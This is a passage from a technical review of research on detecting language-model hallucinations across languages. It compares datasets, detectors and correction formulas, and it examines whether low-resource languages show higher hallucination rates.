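The samples are also small, with about 150 Mu-SHROOM test answers in each of these languages. If the IoU of individual answers has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible for a score between 0 and 1, each average has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06, so a difference of 0.01 between German and English could easily be due to chance.

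### An experiment that could isolate retrieval

A proper test would start with one set of answers. Translators would put English questions and answers into German, say, keep every factual error, and mark the German words that express it. Researchers would then run one detector on the German answers with four kinds of evidence:

- no passages
- the English passages that the search returns for the German question
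- the English passages that it returns for the original English question
- an English passage that a person has chosen because it settles the matter

If the IoU scores are 0.42, 0.54, 0.60 and 0.66, searching across languages causes a loss of 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06. Ordinary search errors, which would also affect English text, cause another loss of 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06. If the detector scores 0.69 on the English answers with the chosen passages, the remaining loss of 0.69 − 0.66 = 0.03 comes from judging German text against English evidence. Because every comparison uses the same answers, differences in difficulty mostly cancel out, and far fewer answers would give a clear result.

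The test should include answers with no errors. Mu-SHROOM's organisers chose answers that seemed to contain hallucinations, so flagging too much hurts a detector's results less than it would in normal use. Kobus and colleagues also want a more balanced dataset. They note that they did not compare their translated queries with multilingual embeddings, and the same experiment could make that comparison by adding a fifth kind of evidence.

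### Detectors trained in many languages

Some researchers skip the search step by giving the detector a reference passage. This measures how well a single detector works across languages when it already has the evidence, but not how well a system finds evidence.

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) describes PsiloQA, a training set in the same 14 languages as Mu-SHROOM. GPT-4o wrote questions and correct answers from Wikipedia passages. Twenty-four other models answered the questions without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked whatever in their answers conflicted with the passage or the correct answer. The labelling cost $535. Three people checked 100 English answers. Their combined marks had an IoU of 0.71 with GPT-4o's, compared with 0.77 between individual people. There was no such check in the other 13 languages.

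The researchers then trained mmBERT, a multilingual model with 307 million parameters, which reads the passage, question and answer together and labels each token. They trained a separate version for each language and one on all 14, and tested them on Mu-SHROOM's human labels. The table gives the IoU for some of the languages.

| Language | Trained on that language | Trained on all 14 | Best Mu-SHROOM team |
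|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Farsi | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Hindi | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Finnish | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Swedish | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Training on data from all the languages raised the average IoU across the 14 languages from 0.47 to 0.57. German gained most, probably because it had only about 1,500 examples of its own, while English had nearly 23,000 and gained nothing. A team that wants a detector for a language with little labelled data should therefore train it on other languages too, although this can lower the score, as it did for Finnish. The comparison with the competition isn't quite fair, because the teams had to find their own evidence, while mmBERT is designed to be given it.

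The multilingual version and the average team both scored highest in Italian and Hindi and lowest in Spanish, Czech and Chinese. Spanish and Chinese both have huge amounts of training text, so a small trained model and 43 very different teams are unlikely to share a weakness in them. Much of the spread between languages in Mu-SHROOM therefore probably comes from its questions, answers and labels.

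Rykov and colleagues also adapted FActScore, with GPT-4o as the verifier, to mark individual words as hallucinated. On PsiloQA's English test data it scored an IoU of 0.26, while mmBERT scored 0.71, although both received the passage. The method marks words that appear often in rejected claims, so the start and end of a marked error tend to be imprecise.

The benchmark *MultiWikiQHalluA* uses planted errors instead. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers to contain plausible, usually subtle mistakes. They did this in 215 languages and trained detectors for 30 European ones. On planted errors, the F1 for detecting unsupported tokens was 0.87 in Danish and 0.86 in German. They did not test the detectors against human labels, and they warn that false alarms may be more common in languages with less training data.

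Obaid ul Islam and colleagues trained the mFAVA detectors on FAVA's English training data, machine-translated into 30 languages. For testing, they used GPT-4 to plant and label errors in all 30 languages, and people also labelled data in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The detectors scored much lower on the human labels than on GPT-4's, so good results on planted errors, including Thoresen and Smart's, probably overstate how well a detector detects real ones.

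### From flags to a hallucination rate

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues wanted to estimate how often models hallucinate, for which a detector doesn't have to be right about every token. They took the corrected count of hallucinations, which is flags times precision divided by recall, and divided it by the number of tokens:

hallucination rate = (P × H) / (R × N),

where H is the number of flagged tokens, N the number of all tokens, P the detector's precision and R its recall. Suppose a detector flags 120 of 1,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8. Then 0.6 × 120 = 72 flags are right. These are 80% of the hallucinated tokens, so there are 72 / 0.8 = 90 of them, and the rate is 9%. Without the correction it would be 12%.

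Precision and recall affect the estimated rate only through their ratio. A much worse detector, with a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.4, would give the same 9% from 120 flags. This is why the researchers were willing to use GPT-4's labels for the 25 languages that had no human ones, even though those labels made the detectors look more accurate than they were. In the five languages with both sets of labels, the two resulting rates had a correlation of 0.83, but both start from the same number of flags, so they would tend to rise and fall together even if the corrections were poor.

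A bigger problem is that precision depends on how common hallucinations are. In the example, the detector wrongly flagged 48 of the 910 correct tokens, a false alarm rate of 5.3%. Suppose it has the same recall and false alarm rate in another language, where only 45 of 1,000 tokens are hallucinated. It then catches 36 of them and wrongly flags about 50 of the 955 correct tokens, for a total of 86 flags. With the precision and recall from the first language, the formula gives 0.6 × 86 / 0.8 ≈ 65 tokens, or 6.5%, but the true rate is 4.5%. The true rate in the first language is twice as high, at 9%, and the formula estimates it correctly. Precision measured on planted errors can therefore make the difference in hallucination rates between languages look smaller than it is.

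A formula based on the false alarm rate avoids this. If f is the share of tokens flagged and a is the false alarm rate,

hallucination rate = (f − a) / (R − a).

For the second language, this gives (0.0864 − 0.0527) / (0.8 − 0.0527) = 4.5%, which is correct. The calculation still requires an accurate recall and false alarm rate for each language, and nobody can be sure of either in Sindhi without labels from people who read it.

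### No link with language resources

The published version of the mFAVA study, from November 2025, covers eleven open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers picked random articles from 30 Wikipedia editions, keeping only those with at least 2,000 characters and signs of collaborative editing. GPT-4 wrote two questions about each article, for a total of 51,133, and the models answered them. The detector checked the answers against the native-language article, so it used no English evidence.

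The models' average hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12% of tokens. Hebrew had the highest rate of any language, 16.8%, and Sindhi had the lowest, 5.8%, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles or with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages often used for training. Models wrote longer answers in languages with more resources, so they produced more hallucinated tokens in total, but not a higher share.

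Differences between models were clearer. Smaller models hallucinated more overall, and the gap between small and large models was wider among those that supported many languages. Models that officially supported more languages also had higher hallucination rates, with a correlation of 0.88. However, the reported p-value of 0.049 is what that correlation would give with only five data points, so a single unusual model family could have produced it.

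### Studies that found a gap

Three other studies reached a different conclusion:

| Study | Models | Task | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | 11 open models, 2 to 9 billion parameters | Questions about native Wikipedia articles | Native article | No link with resources |
| Thoresen and Smart | 5 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Questions with the passage supplied | Native passage | More errors in Danish and Icelandic |
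| Shafayat and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Biographies of national leaders | English Wikipedia | Fewest errors in English |
| Chataigner and colleagues | 6 open models, 7 to 72 billion | Biographies of 485 famous people | English and native summaries | More errors in low-resource languages |

Shafayat and colleagues used their Multi-FAct method to score biographies that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about the people who led each country in 2015. Both models had clearly higher FActScores in English, Spanish, French, German and Swahili than in Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. English answers also contained many more correct facts. Swahili scored higher than Chinese despite having far less digital text, so the amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain the scores. In every language, the models were more accurate about leaders in North America and Europe.

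Chataigner and colleagues tested 19 languages and found performance gaps between high-, medium- and low-resource ones. The largest Qwen model did best overall. But they discarded answers in the wrong language, and the models seldom managed to write in Javanese or Malay, so the scores for these two languages come from few answers.

Thoresen and Smart tested whether models add unsupported information when they are given the passage, so their rates don't measure how often a model's statements are false. The next table shows the share of answers in which the detector flagged at least one token.

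| Language | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | Cogito-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| German | 17% | 4% | 6% |
| Danish | 52% | 12% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 60% | 26% | 19% |

Vázquez and colleagues checked 100 randomly sampled Mu-SHROOM answers in each of nine languages and counted 97 factual mistakes in Arabic, 96 in Chinese, 66 in Spanish, 57 in French and 46 in Basque. These human counts don't settle the disagreement, partly because different models wrote the answers in different languages. Basque also had 68 mistakes of grammar or wording, which may help explain why it had the fewest factual mistakes, since a garbled sentence may not state a fact clearly enough to be wrong.

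### Real differences or detector error

Detector error probably explains some of the gap in Multi-FAct. In the round-trip translation test, the detector's scores were slightly too high for English, Spanish, French, German and Swahili, and too low for Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. Shafayat and colleagues found the same two groups among the chatbots' biographies. Translation could therefore create a gap of up to 5.5 points between languages whose original texts were equally accurate.

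It can't explain everything, however. Shafayat and colleagues used the same detector, people and reference for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in low-resource languages. The improvement must come mainly from the models, so GPT-3.5 must really have been less accurate in those languages. Thoresen and Smart's results support the same argument. With one detector for Danish, the share of flagged answers fell from 52% for the smallest model to 8% for the largest, while in English it fell only from 7% to 3%.

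The figures for the larger models are less certain. The German detector misclassified 10.5% of tokens in its own test data, while the hallucination rates measured for the four larger models in German were only 3% to 5% of tokens. The researchers didn't correct for this error. They also point out that software often splits words in low-resource languages into more tokens. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of tokens at random, an answer with 10 tokens has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and an answer with 20 tokens has an 18% chance. Icelandic answers could therefore look worse than English ones with the same content. But only a considerably higher false alarm rate could produce the whole difference between 19% and 3%.

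Answer length also affects FActScore. If models write less in low-resource languages, as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found, the length penalty in Chataigner and colleagues' formula lowers their scores in those languages even when every claim is true. A rate per token doesn't have this problem. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from how much the models wrote rather than how accurate they were.

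The choice of reference also matters. When Chataigner and colleagues replaced the English summaries with native ones, the gap between high- and low-resource languages narrowed by 8 points. This is consistent with the English reference having favoured high-resource languages, though the small verifier's trouble with other languages may also have narrowed the gap. Thoresen and Smart used native passages and still found a gap.

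The studies also used questions about different subjects. A biography test covers the same people in every language, and a model's training data probably contains much less about the president of Uruguay in Bengali than in English. The mFAVA questions come from articles that Bengali or Sindhi editors chose to write. The training data may cover those subjects better, or the questions may be easier when the articles are less detailed. A language could therefore have a normal hallucination rate on subjects in its own Wikipedia and a high rate on subjects that people elsewhere write about.

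Evidence from outside these four studies suggests that the gap between languages is real when the facts are the same. In Shen and colleagues' test on Wikidata facts, GPT-4o gave false answers twice as often in the least-resourced languages as in English. The mFAVA result covers 30 languages, but it is weaker evidence against a gap than that number suggests, because its correction can make rates look more alike and it had human labels only in languages with plenty of text. It still shows that a low-resource language need not have a high measured rate, and that findings from the studies based on English Wikipedia can't be assumed to apply to other kinds of questions.

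Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same models two sets of questions in each language, one translated from a common list and the other written from that language's own articles. Native speakers would then label a few hundred answers per language, checking them against sources of any kind and including enough correct answers to measure the detectors' false alarm rate. Labels in Sindhi or Icelandic would be more useful than more labels in German or Chinese, where people have already checked the detectors.
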